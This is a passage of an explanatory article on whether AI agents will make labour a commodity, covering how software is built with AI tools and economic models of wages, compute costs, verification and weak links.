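# AI, the falling cost of software and office work, and whether labour becomes a commodity

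## What it would mean for labour to become a commodity, and how software is made

Commoditised labour is work that buyers can specify, check and buy from any supplier, human or machine, at a price close to what the machine costs to run. The idea spread in 2025 and 2026, as software companies began to hand whole programming tasks to AI agents. These agents are programs built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They plan a job, carry out the steps and correct some of their own mistakes. Some economists and technologists expect the same change in other office work and then in physical work, until the cost of computing sets the price of most work. Others think human work will still be priced separately, because some tasks will still need people or because buyers will want a person to do them.

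### What counts as a commodity

Copper, sugar and wheat are textbook commodities. One tonne of a given grade serves as well as another, so a buyer has no reason to ask which mine or farm it came from, and a seller who charges more than the rest loses the sale. This competition pushes the price towards marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas traces the pattern to industrialisation. People once knew the weaver who made their shirt, but factory production separated the shirt's value from its maker.

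Work would fit this description if four conditions held together:

1. The buyer can specify the work in advance.
2. The buyer can check the result, at a cost well below what the result is worth.
3. Suppliers are interchangeable, so switching costs the buyer nothing.
4. Supply expands at near-constant cost, so a thousand extra orders do not bid up the price.

A lot of human work already comes close to meeting the first three conditions. A taxi passenger can say where to go, can see whether the car got there, and rarely minds who drives. But a taxi firm that wants many more drivers has to pay them enough to leave other jobs, so its costs rise as it grows. AI most directly affects this last condition. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes AI as a form of labour that firms can copy almost instantly and scale up at low marginal cost, which no one can do with a trained accountant. But a near-constant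 cost can still be high. An agent that used $300 of computing an hour could be a commodity at that price, and most workers would have little to fear from it.

Checking may be the hardest condition to meet. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. They expect pay for any work that a metric can capture to drop towards the marginal cost of computing, regardless of the work's prestige or the training it requires. Their model also includes work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Firms may buy it anyway. Prices could then fall even though the work never met the definition of a commodity, because buyers would not know what they were getting.

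The exceptions fit the same scheme. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) treats cheap machine output as a new benchmark against which human workers must justify their price, and lists cases where the benchmark matters less. Checking is the obstacle when errors have serious consequences or when judging the work takes knowledge that nobody has written down. Suppliers are not interchangeable if the law requires a responsible human or the customer simply wants one.

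An older literature uses the word "commodity" differently. Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, wrote that workers sell their labour-power, meaning their capacity to work, for a definite period because they have nothing else to sell, and that its value rests on what it costs to keep and replace a worker. A celebrated surgeon on a salary therefore sells a commodity in Marx's sense, but not in the economist's, because patients care who operates. Karl Polanyi, in the chapter *The Self-Regulating Market and the Fictitious Commodities* of *The Great Transformation*, called labour a "fictitious" commodity because real commodities are produced for sale and human life is not. The International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted a similar principle in its Declaration of Philadelphia of 10 May 1944, which Hansard (1944), the record of Britain's Parliament, printed a month later. The declaration's first article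 states that "labour is not a commodity", and the ILO annexed the text to its constitution. That is a claim about how societies ought to treat workers, so no price trend can refute it. Companies do produce an AI agent's work for sale, which makes it a commodity even on Polanyi's terms, but the people competing with it still need an income to live on.

### From programming to everything else

The argument for commoditised labour is a chain of six claims, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

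1. AI agents can do software tasks. Tests that give agents whole jobs to complete alone bear on this.
2. The cost of an accepted result falls. Randomised experiments with programmers are the cleanest evidence. Activity records from software teams cover far more people with less control, and company reports and surveys add what managers and workers believe is happening.
3. Buyers stop caring who, or what, did the work. Freelance markets offer some evidence, since clients there can choose between a person and a machine.
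4. The price of the work follows the cost of computing. The relevant figures are the prices of AI use, freelance work and software products, together with payroll and hiring data.
5. The same happens in other office work. Here the evidence comes from experiments and usage records in other occupations, and again from payrolls.
6. Robots extend the process to physical work. Records of robots and driverless vehicles in service, and of what they cost, bear on this.

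The word "accepted" in the second claim matters because review and failed attempts add to the cost. Suppose that each attempt by an agent costs *a* in computing and *v* in a reviewer's time, that a share *p* of attempts passes, and that failures are tried again. The average cost of an accepted result is then (*a* + *v*) / *p*. With invented figures of $2 for computing, $30 for review and a pass rate of one half, each accepted result costs $64. Free computing would reduce that only to $60, while raising the pass rate to nine in ten, with computing still at $2, would reduce it to about $36. So as long as a person has to review every attempt, a collapse in the price of computing can leave the cost of finished work almost unchanged.

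Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed much of the chain in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that agents had already changed programming permanently, that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027, and that the cost of intelligence should eventually approach the cost of electricity. In his earlier essay *Three Observations*, he estimated that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. But *The Gentle Singularity* also contains a reason to doubt the third claim. Altman wrote that people by nature care about other people and do not care very much about machines. Imas makes a similar point in economic terms, arguing that as people grow richer, they may spend more on things whose value they cannot separate from the human who provided them.

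*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives a more careful version of the middle of the chain. It starts from two trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, and better algorithms cut the computing a given job needs to about a third. Together these trends cut the job's cost to a quarter or less each year. At a fourfold drop each year, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Cheap and widespread supply would then lead to standard products and interchangeable suppliers, as it did with mechanical industry, and the work would become a commodity.

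Genewein and colleagues' conclusion covers only work that today's AI can do. More capable models may need far more computing, and in contests such as cyber-defence, where an attacker can always buy a better model, both sides may keep paying for the best available. Older AI abilities might therefore sell at commodity prices while the newest stay expensive. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge that many tasks may still need people.

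Each claim can hold while the next one fails. Clients might be indifferent between a person and a machine and still pay far more than the cost of computing, if one AI company had no serious rival. The fourth claim therefore needs competition among the machines' owners as well as between machines and people. In the extreme case, where computing can do all economically valuable work, *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) finds that wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing needed to replace the worker. The last two claims are about breadth, and they could fail even if the first four held. Software could become a commodity trade while nursing and plumbing went on much as before. The fourth claim also faces a separate problem in physical work, since a company can copy a program in seconds but has to build every robot.

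### How a piece of software gets made

Writing code is only one stage of making software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual sequence of stages on GitHub, the largest site where programmers store and share their work.

Suppose an online shop wants customers to be able to change a delivery address after they have paid. Someone first records the request as an issue, an entry in a shared list where the team works out what it wants, including what should happen if the parcel has already left. A programmer takes the issue and writes the code on a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect anyone else's. From time to time the programmer groups related changes, describes them briefly and saves them as a commit, which the team can later undo. When the feature seems finished, the programmer opens a pull request, a set of changes submitted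 for colleagues to examine. In code review, colleagues read the changes, ask for alterations and, once satisfied, merge them into the main code. The team later packages the accumulated changes into a release, a numbered version with a list of what is new. Customers then have to notice the new feature and use it.

Many lines of code go into one release, and people make decisions at every step between writing the code and releasing it. A study that counts commits therefore measures work that is still several steps away from what customers receive.

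AI entered this process in three generations. Autocomplete came first, with the launch of GitHub Copilot in June 2022. It reads what the programmer has typed so far and suggests the next few lines, which the programmer accepts or ignores. Chatbots followed within months, but programmers had to copy code back and forth by hand. Interactive agents removed the need for this copying from early 2025. The programmer describes a task, and the agent searches the project, edits several files, runs the code and revises its work, while the programmer watches and approves the changes. On 19 May 2025 GitHub introduced an autonomous agent, to which programmers can assign an issue as they would to a colleague. It starts up a computer in the cloud, finds the relevant code, makes and tests its changes, and notifies the programmer when a pull request is ready for review. Some tools, such as Anthropic's Claude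 Code and OpenAI's Codex, now work both interactively and autonomously.

Demirer and colleagues, writing in May 2026, matched each generation to the stages it reaches:

| Tool | Code and files | Commits and pull requests | Projects and releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Speeds up the writing of lines | No role | No role |
| Interactive agent | Writes them; the programmer reviews | Helps the programmer prepare them | No role |
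| Autonomous agent | Writes them, with or without review | Produces them, with or without review | No role |

Under what Demirer and colleagues call partial automation, the AI's output is worth nothing until a person has reviewed it. If a team's reviewer can get through ten pull requests a day, the team can merge only ten a day, whether its agents produce twelve or twelve hundred. Full automation removes the reviewer and therefore the limit, which greatly changes the economics of using an agent even if it writes no better code than before.

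### Substitutes and complements

Economists would call the agent's code and the reviewer's time complements. In a bakery, gas and electric ovens are substitutes, because the baker can use more gas if electricity becomes expensive. Dough and oven space are complements. A machine that kneads ten times as fast will not produce ten times as much bread if the oven holds only forty loaves, so a baker who buys the machine will soon want a second oven.

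The elasticity of substitution measures how far firms shift their mix of two inputs when the relative price changes. If one input becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to the other and firms shift the mix by more than 1 percent, the elasticity is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes. If the elasticity is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output. Economists call such a limit a bottleneck or a weak link.

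A single AI tool can be both a substitute for labour and a complement to it. Code from an agent replaces code that a programmer would have typed, which lowers the price of typing code. But someone still has to review the code and decide what to build, and an abundance of code may make those people more valuable. Much of the disagreement over commoditised labour is about which relation will dominate and for how long, since a better agent can replace work that now complements it, most obviously review.

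### Why software came first

Demirer and colleagues give two reasons why language models became good at programming early: code has a strict structure, and there was a lot of it to train on. Programmers had published their code for years, often with the history of each change and the discussion around it. Few other occupations have left such a record. Hospitals and law firms keep many documents, but most are private.

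Code is also unusually easy to check by machine. A programmer can write a test that feeds a function known inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers, and a computer can run thousands of these tests in minutes. AI developers use the same tests in training. The model makes many attempts, the computer runs them, and the training process reinforces those that pass. Wei's general rule, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, says that older software automated what people could specify, while AI automates what they can verify. Both are rules of thumb, because verifiability has no agreed unit, but they fit the order in which AI products caught on. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first to do so were those whose output a person could judge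 in seconds, including short pieces of code.

Automatic tests thus help both to train the model and to show the buyer whether to accept the work. In both roles, they catch only the faults that their author thought of, and code that passes every test can still be so tangled that the next programmer finds it hard to work with.

Software also faced few legal barriers. In most countries anyone may write it for money without a licence, whereas a doctor has to answer for a diagnosis and an auditor has to sign the accounts. Software for aircraft and medical devices is an exception and has strict rules. Mistakes often do little harm, because a team can reject a bad pull request or undo a commit before any customer sees it. Few occupations combine all these advantages, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates from software may not apply to other fields.

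## Theory: how the price of work could fall to the cost of computing

Economists who study how far AI could lower the price of work usually assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of work people do, and ask what a person's work would still be worth. In their models, no employer pays a person more than a machine would cost for the same result. The economists disagree about what the machine will cost and what else might be scarce.

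### What a worker is worth when compute can do the job

Restrepo assumes that AGI arrives, so that some finite amount of compute can replace a person in any task, and that the stock of compute, though finite at any moment, grows without end. Automating a task uses compute that could have done something else, so a task may be possible to automate long before it is worth automating.

In the model, the amount *X* of any kind of work is

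*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

where *L* is the work people do, *Q* is the compute that firms assign to the job, and *α* is the compute it takes to match one unit of human work. If *α* is 100, ten people and 500 units of compute together do 15 units of work. The plus sign already makes people and machines interchangeable. Restrepo covers physical work by letting *Q* include the energy that machines use. A therapist's human touch enters as a high *α*, on the view that enough compute would make up for any shortcoming. A patient who wants a human being, whatever the machine can do, has no place in the formula.

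Restrepo then sorts work by its role in growth. Work is a bottleneck if output can rise without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also rises without limit. Energy, logistics and science are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, meaning that output can keep growing while both the amount of the work and the value of an extra unit stay limited. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples, but which work falls into each group will depend on what people in the future want.

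Firms eventually automate every bottleneck. If only people produced energy while compute did everything else, energy would become ever scarcer relative to other goods, because the number of workers is fixed and compute keeps growing. The price of energy work would then rise without limit. But compute can do that work too, using *α* units of compute. Once the price of the work exceeds the value of those units, firms switch to compute, however large *α* is. Some supplementary work may always be done by people, because its price never rises enough to make automation worthwhile.

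This changes how people and machines combine. While they do different essential jobs, each makes the other more valuable, and a new machine raises the worth of the worker beside it. Once compute can do all the essential jobs, an hour of human work simply frees the compute that would otherwise have done it. In the simplest case, where every kind of work is a bottleneck and doubling all inputs doubles output, total output becomes

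*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *H* is all human work converted into units of compute, and *A* is the output that one more unit of compute yields. Extra compute now raises output without making anyone's work more valuable.

The compute-equivalent units (CEU) of a skill are the amount of compute needed to replicate the most demanding task that people with the skill can do. Workers in a competitive market earn what their work adds, so the wage for a skill is *A* × CEU. Workers in supplementary jobs that people still do may earn less than this but never more, because firms would automate the job if the wage were higher.

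If a skill is worth 100 units of compute and each unit costs $0.50, the wage is $50. Suppose the workforce is ten such workers, together worth 1,000 units. If the economy also has 1,000 units of compute, total income is $1,000 and the workers receive half of it. If it has 99,000 units, total income is $50,000 and the workers still receive $500, which is now 1 percent. As compute grows further, the labour share approaches zero while the wage stays at $50.

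The real economy is a long way from that point. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, using a 2023 estimate, and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, all the world's computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Estimates of the long-run limit reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, and the capacity of billions of brains would be negligible by comparison. Brains are only a loose guide to *α*, though, because a program may need far more or far less computing than a brain for the same task.

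Wages stay positive throughout, and on average they exceed their level before AGI. Restrepo argues that some workers could always withdraw into a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. In an efficient market they would already have done so if it raised total output, so their work outside the zone must be worth at least as much as what they would produce inside it. This applies to total wages, so people with particular skills can still lose. The argument also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Workers in a real AGI-free zone would need land as well, and would have to bid against data centres for it.

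If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise during the transition. If compute is plentiful and algorithms are the constraint, each breakthrough brings sudden automation, and workers lose their scarcity premium as soon as a machine can do the last task that only they could do.

### The ceiling in dollars

The same logic gives an hourly figure. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, rejects the common idea that agents are workers whom anyone can copy for nothing, which would push wages to zero. An agent runs on chips and electricity, which cost money and take time to expand. Let *r* be the rent for one chip for an hour, *k* the chip-hours that go into one hour of agent work, and *λ* the hours of agent work that match one hour of a person's. An employer can then buy the equivalent of a human hour for *λ* × *k* × *r*. A person who charges more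 loses the work to the agent, so for anyone still employed on the task the wage *W* must satisfy

*W* ≤ *λ* · *k* · *r*

If people and agents both do the task, the two sides of the formula are equal. The formula doesn't include the number of available workers. A shortage of paralegals normally raises their pay, but on tasks that agents do equally well, it would only send more work to the agents.

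Zhu applies the formula using prices from 2024 and 2025, with Nvidia's H100 chip at $2 an hour. An agent running on a leading model uses one chip-hour per hour of work. If it gets as much done in an hour as a person does, the ceiling is $2 an hour. For simple jobs that a small model can handle, such as sorting documents, Zhu assumes a twentieth of the computing, which lowers the ceiling to 10 cents an hour.

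H100 rents have risen since then. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. With Zhu's other inputs unchanged, the hourly ceilings become:

| Case | Zhu's rent ($2.00) | Transactions, October 2026 ($2.74) | Advertised rate, October 2026 ($3.53) |
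|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, parity | $0.10 | $0.14 | $0.18 |
| Leading model, agent twice as productive | $1.00 | $1.37 | $1.77 |
| Leading model, parity | $2.00 | $2.74 | $3.53 |
| Leading model, person twice as productive | $4.00 | $5.48 | $7.06 |

Of the table's inputs, only the rent is a market price. Zhu assumes *k*, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 2 chip-hours for a leading model, and picks values of *λ* to span the possibilities. Zhu cites experiments in which AI saved people 14 to 40 percent of their time, but those people worked with an AI assistant, whereas *λ* depends on what an agent produces alone. The table therefore illustrates the mechanism but is of little use for predicting what any actual worker will earn.

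The ceiling on the price of work can also rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that H100 rents had gone up 40 percent, after demand for coding agents and other AI services outran the supply of chips. People renting this chip did not benefit from the trend described by Genewein and colleagues, in which a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median posted rate for the newest generation of chips went from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. But changes in the mix of listings from month to month can move the median, and a newer chip generally does more work per hour, so the cost of a given job can fall even as rents rise. Restrepo's model also allows for rising rents, because a breakthrough that opens new kinds of work to compute can make each unit of compute more valuable for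 a time.

Zhu's formula leaves out review and failed attempts. With these included, an accepted result costs (*a* + *v*) / *p*. If computing costs $2.74 (*a*), review costs a hypothetical $30 (*v*) and half of attempts pass (*p*), the employer pays about $65 for the equivalent of an hour's work. A person whose work needed no review could charge up to that amount, more than twenty times the cost of the computing. This ceiling approaches Zhu's figures only as review becomes cheap and failures become rare.

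It also assumes that competition keeps the price of an agent close to its computing cost. If only a few companies sell models good enough for the job, they can add a markup. Charging five times the computing cost would raise the $2.74 ceiling to $13.70. A single seller might price its agent just below the human wage. Wages would then hardly fall, but the seller would take most of the orders and keep nearly all of the saving. Zhu's analysis implies that breaking up a monopoly in AI chips would make AI cheaper for buyers but would thereby lower the ceiling on wages. A tax on compute would raise the ceiling, to the extent that chip owners passed the tax on in higher rents.

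### Skill and measurability

The ceiling applies to each task separately. Zhu compares a junior paralegal with a senior litigator. The paralegal spends roughly 80 percent of the job extracting clauses, comparing contracts with templates and writing summaries, while the litigator spends about 70 percent on strategy, clients and court appearances. Cheap agents compete with the paralegal for most of this work, but they may make the litigator's time more valuable, since strategy and advocacy complement cheap research. Pay in the two jobs could then diverge, although both require a similar formal education.

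According to Catalini and colleagues, the litigator is protected by how hard it is to capture a good result in data, not by seniority. They contrast this with the computer age, when economists found that new technology favoured educated workers. An engineer who makes programs run faster does highly skilled work, but the result can be measured with a stopwatch. A care assistant who notices that a patient is frightened may have no degree, yet the result is much harder to score. On this account, the price of the engineer's work collapses before the price of the care assistant's.

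Their formula for the cost of checking a piece of work is *w* × *t* / *S*, where *w* is the checker's pay, *t* is the time before the truth about the work comes out, and *S* is the checker's experience. A compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, reports some errors within milliseconds. A start-up investment may take years to prove itself, and whoever approved it remains answerable all that time. Experience cuts the cost because an expert can often tell early how things will turn out. Set against the cost of automation, this gives four zones:

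| | Affordable to check | Too costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe industrial" work: price falls towards the cost of compute | "Runaway risk": firms are tempted to use agents unchecked |
| Costly to automate | "Human artisan" work: people do it and others can judge it | "Pure tacit" work: people do it and few can judge it |

Work can move between zones. Junior workers gain the experience needed to check work by doing routine tasks, which agents are taking over. In the simplest version of the model, the stock of experience settles at the amount of routine work and simulated practice people do, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If agents take half the routine work and no practice replaces it, experience eventually halves. At unchanged pay, checking then costs twice as much, and some work drops out of the safe zone. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing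 junior loop". It raises experts' pay by making them scarcer, while a second mechanism, the "codifier's curse", lowers it because each correction an expert makes can become training data for the system that later replaces them. The model assumes both mechanisms. Their net effect on pay will depend on how fast AI learns from corrections and how fast the supply of experts shrinks.

### Why wages could rise before they collapse

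The argument so far has mostly been about the end point, but Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, concentrate on the years before it. They break work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the compute a machine would need. Capital, which here includes computers and robots as well as factories, can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, so output requires some of each.

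Automation has two opposite effects on pay. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that still need people. It also pushes workers from automated tasks into the remaining ones, where competition between them lowers pay. Labour stays scarce as long as the automated share of tasks is below *K*/(*K* + *L*), where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. Past that point, some people do the same tasks as machines, and a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital.

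In one of their examples, there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and tasks are strong complements. Wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. They start to fall at about 83 percent, when one task in six still needs a person, and drop by about 85 percent. Workers could not have predicted this fall from the trend in pay alone.

More capital can prevent the fall, because it keeps labour scarce. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of it:

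| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, never all | They rise with output, which grows about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete; growth reaches 18 percent a year |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
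| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, with a long tail that stays human | They collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

The order of events is more informative than the years and growth rates, which depend on parameters chosen for illustration. The bout-of-automation scenario is the closest match for a world in which AI quickly takes over office work but struggles with much of the rest. In that scenario, wages collapse even though humans keep many tasks permanently, and wages recover only once there is enough new capital to make labour scarce again.

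Wages can collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, whereas Restrepo finds that average wages end up higher than before AGI. Much of the difference comes from their starting points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no automated work. Korinek and Suh begin with machines already doing about 61 percent of tasks, so wages in their model fall from a level that earlier machines had helped to raise. In their basic model, with technology otherwise unchanged, the wage after full automation equals the wage with no automation. Both results can hold, even if workers end up earning less than they do today.

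### Land, energy and wages below subsistence

These models mostly assume that the economy can make more of whatever it needs. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) explains the effect of this assumption by comparing three eras. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce, and population growth held wages near subsistence. Afterwards, labour became the scarce input, and its returns grew about twentyfold. With AGI, output becomes *Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*), where *A* here is the level of technology, *K* is ordinary capital, *L* is human labour and *M* is machines that can do a person's work. Adding machines then has the same direct effect on wages as adding workers.

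In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) considers what happens if other inputs grow more slowly than computing. Ordinary capital might be the scarce input at first, since the world's stock of computing doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. Later, the scarce inputs would be land and energy, which investment cannot expand indefinitely.

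Suppose land earns a tenth of income and stays fixed while capital and labour (including machine labour) both grow a thousandfold. In the standard formula that Barnett uses, wages change by a factor of 1,000 to the power of −0.1, so they halve. Technology that doubled output from the same inputs would cancel the loss, which is why Barnett thinks wages could hold up or rise for many years after AGI, while innovation is fast. But innovation has physical limits. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, the scarcity of land would push wages down as labour and capital kept growing.

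In an economy with only human workers, wages have a floor at subsistence level, because starvation shrinks the workforce until wages recover. AGI removes that floor, since machines can keep working at any wage that covers their energy costs. If an AI system does more work per unit of energy than a person, wages can settle below the cost of food. Barnett guesses that the chance of this is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These estimates are only about wages, and people could still live well on dividends, benefits or charity.

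Korinek and Suh find a milder version of the same problem. When a fixed resource such as minerals earns a tenth of income, wages peak after about 10 years and then fall, even in their business-as-usual scenario. Labour is no longer scarce after about 25 years.

Restrepo replies that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, total income from work, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That would help people who own some land, but a tenant with only work to sell would face lower wages and higher rent.

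### The comparative-advantage objection

The usual objection to this theory goes back to the economist David Ricardo. Even if machines are better than people at everything, their advantage is larger in some tasks than in others. People can specialise where their disadvantage is smallest, and both they and the machines' owners gain from trade.

Suppose a machine can produce ten drawings or two translations in an hour, and a person can produce one drawing or one translation. Each translation the machine produces means five fewer drawings, compared with one fewer for the person, so the person should translate. If there is enough compute for machines to do both jobs, a translation sells for five drawings. The person then earns five drawings an hour instead of the one they could produce alone, as Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage predicts.

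If the machine improves to eight translations an hour, each translation takes it as long as 1.25 drawings. The person still has a comparative advantage in translating, but the wage has fallen from five drawings to 1.25. Korinek describes this as a worsening of the terms of trade and compares it to what happened to horses. Horses and people have always had comparative advantages relative to each other, yet the combustion engine greatly reduced what a horse is worth. The principle of comparative advantage guarantees that trade is better than no trade at a given moment, but it doesn't determine how large the gain is. Barnett adds that the principle is compatible with a wage too low to buy food.

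Restrepo disputes a different part of the argument, that people and machines will each keep to their own jobs. In Ricardo's example with two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialise. If the other is large enough, it makes both goods, and its costs set the price at which they trade. The AGI economy corresponds to the large country. Leaving an essential job entirely to people would create the imbalance described earlier, in which everything grows except that job.

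The objection from comparative advantage is strongest while compute is scarce. If machines are fully occupied with more valuable work, they do not compete for translations, and people can earn more for them than the computing would cost. Comparative advantage also gives wages a floor. The person in the example can go back to drawing, so the wage never drops below one drawing an hour. Restrepo's AGI-free zone rests on the same idea. This floor disappears if drawing requires land or energy that machine owners will pay more for, as happened to horses, whose pasture had other uses. Whether comparative advantage protects living standards therefore depends largely on who controls inputs such as land and energy.

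### What remains of workers' bargaining power

None of these models includes unions, strikes or negotiation, and in all of them pay equals what a worker adds to output. They can still show how much output would fall if people refused to work. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed". In the earlier example, if half the workers stop, output falls by a quarter with 1,000 units of compute and by 0.5 percent with 99,000 units.

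A single employer faces the same choice between workers and AI much sooner. Once a worker's pay has reached Zhu's ceiling, replacing that worker costs nothing extra, so threatening to leave gives the worker no bargaining power. People who check the AI's work, or are legally required to sign off on it, would keep their bargaining power for longer. So would workers at any firm that depends on one expensive AI supplier, because the supplier's markup makes them more expensive to replace.

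Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, whose essays Restrepo cites, extend the point to politics. Governments that depend on oil revenue often neglect their citizens' education and welfare because they do not need those citizens' taxes. Drago and Laine expect states and companies that depend on AI revenue to be tempted to neglect people in the same way. A company has little reason to train people it will not hire, and a government has less reason to educate people whose work yields no tax. Their argument assumes that a falling share of income leads to a loss of political power, which the wage models do not show. Oil revenue does not always have this effect. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it used the revenue to build a large public fund.

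The redistribution would be easy to afford. With 99,000 units of compute in the example, the owners of compute receive $49,500 and workers receive $500, so a tax of about 1 percent on compute income would roughly double workers' income. Korinek expects that a small share of AGI's extra output could compensate those whose wages fall. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out its returns. Either would need a government willing to collect the money when workers could no longer put much pressure on it by withholding their work.

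## Theory: why human work could keep its price

Compute sets the price of work only if it can do every essential task and buyers do not mind whether a person did the work. Either condition may fail. A separate argument is about the number of jobs. If AI makes a product much cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that producers need as many workers as before.

### Weak links

The economist Michael Kremer published the O-ring model in 1993 and named it after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. As Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the model multiplies the quality of the production steps together instead of adding them up, so small errors compound. If a product takes ten steps and each goes right 99 percent of the time, about 90 percent of the products work, but if each step goes right 95 percent of the time, only about 60 percent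 do.

Multiplication also makes each step more valuable as the others improve. Suppose each of ten steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, and a machine raises nine of them to 99 percent. Perfecting the tenth step, which a person still does, would now add about 9 percentage points to the overall success rate, compared with about 4 before the machine. In a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) reprints, the economist David Autor applies this to automation in general, arguing that machines that make some steps cheaper, faster or more reliable raise the value of the steps people still do.

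Economists usually work with a less extreme version, in which a surplus of one input makes up for a little of the shortage of another. Let *X* be the output of an automated step, such as writing code, and *Z* the output of a human step, such as review. The constant-elasticity formula for the final output *Y* is

*Y* = (*b* · *X*^ρ + (1 − *b*) · *Z*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where *b* is the weight of the automated step and σ is the elasticity of substitution. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.25, which matches an estimate from software teams' activity records, ρ is −3. If *X* and *Z* both start at 1, so does *Y*. Doubling *X* gives (0.5/8 + 0.5)^(−1/3), or 1.21, so twice as much code raises final output by 21 percent. With unlimited code the first term vanishes and output stops at 1.26. The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity:

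| Elasticity of substitution | Automated input doubles | Automated input rises tenfold | Unlimited automated input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +21% | +26% | +26% |
| 0.5 | +33% | +82% | +100% |
| 2 | +46% | +333% | No limit |

The same formula gives the pay for each step, if each earns what it adds to output. At an elasticity of 0.25, code and review each start with half the income. After code doubles, review earns 89 percent, and its hourly pay more than doubles. This is the simplest case for human work keeping its price, but it assumes that the number of reviewers stays the same. If all the programmers displaced by the machine became reviewers and doubled the supply of review, hourly pay for review would fall back to its starting level.

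The result fails when a machine can do the remaining step. More compute can then increase both *X* and *Z*, and doubling both doubles output, whatever the elasticity. Restrepo expects this to happen to every bottleneck eventually. If so, a low elasticity makes a bottleneck limit output more, but only until a machine can do that step.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure how much weak links matter for the whole American economy. They use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Most studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour find values below 1, and one review puts the average at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as an upper limit, because they include the effect of firms switching some tasks from people to machines. They also cite the share of private business income going to computers, which fell from about 4.3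 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though a chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as one would expect of an input whose usefulness depends on scarcer things. Those figures predate most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

Their history also contains a warning for anyone counting on a bottleneck. Had American businesses automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 percent of the growth in productivity since then would have disappeared, even with machines improving at their actual pace on the tasks they already did. Most of the gain came from machines moving into tasks that people had been doing. (To find out which tasks those were, Jones and Tonetti queried ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they themselves call heroic.)

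When Jones and Tonetti run the model forward with automation following its historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes explode around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly concludes that growth speeds up only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. Automating the last tasks could take a long time. In a model where automation depends on data, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, find that the share of tasks done by people shrinks ever more slowly, even if it eventually reaches zero. If the share fell in inverse proportion to time, for example, getting from 10 percent to 1 percent would take nine times as long as the whole period before it. Workers would then have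 decades to earn a living from the remaining tasks, but they would not necessarily become rich, because long-run wages in Farboodi, Koh and Xia's model stagnate while output explodes.

### When a machine takes over part of a job

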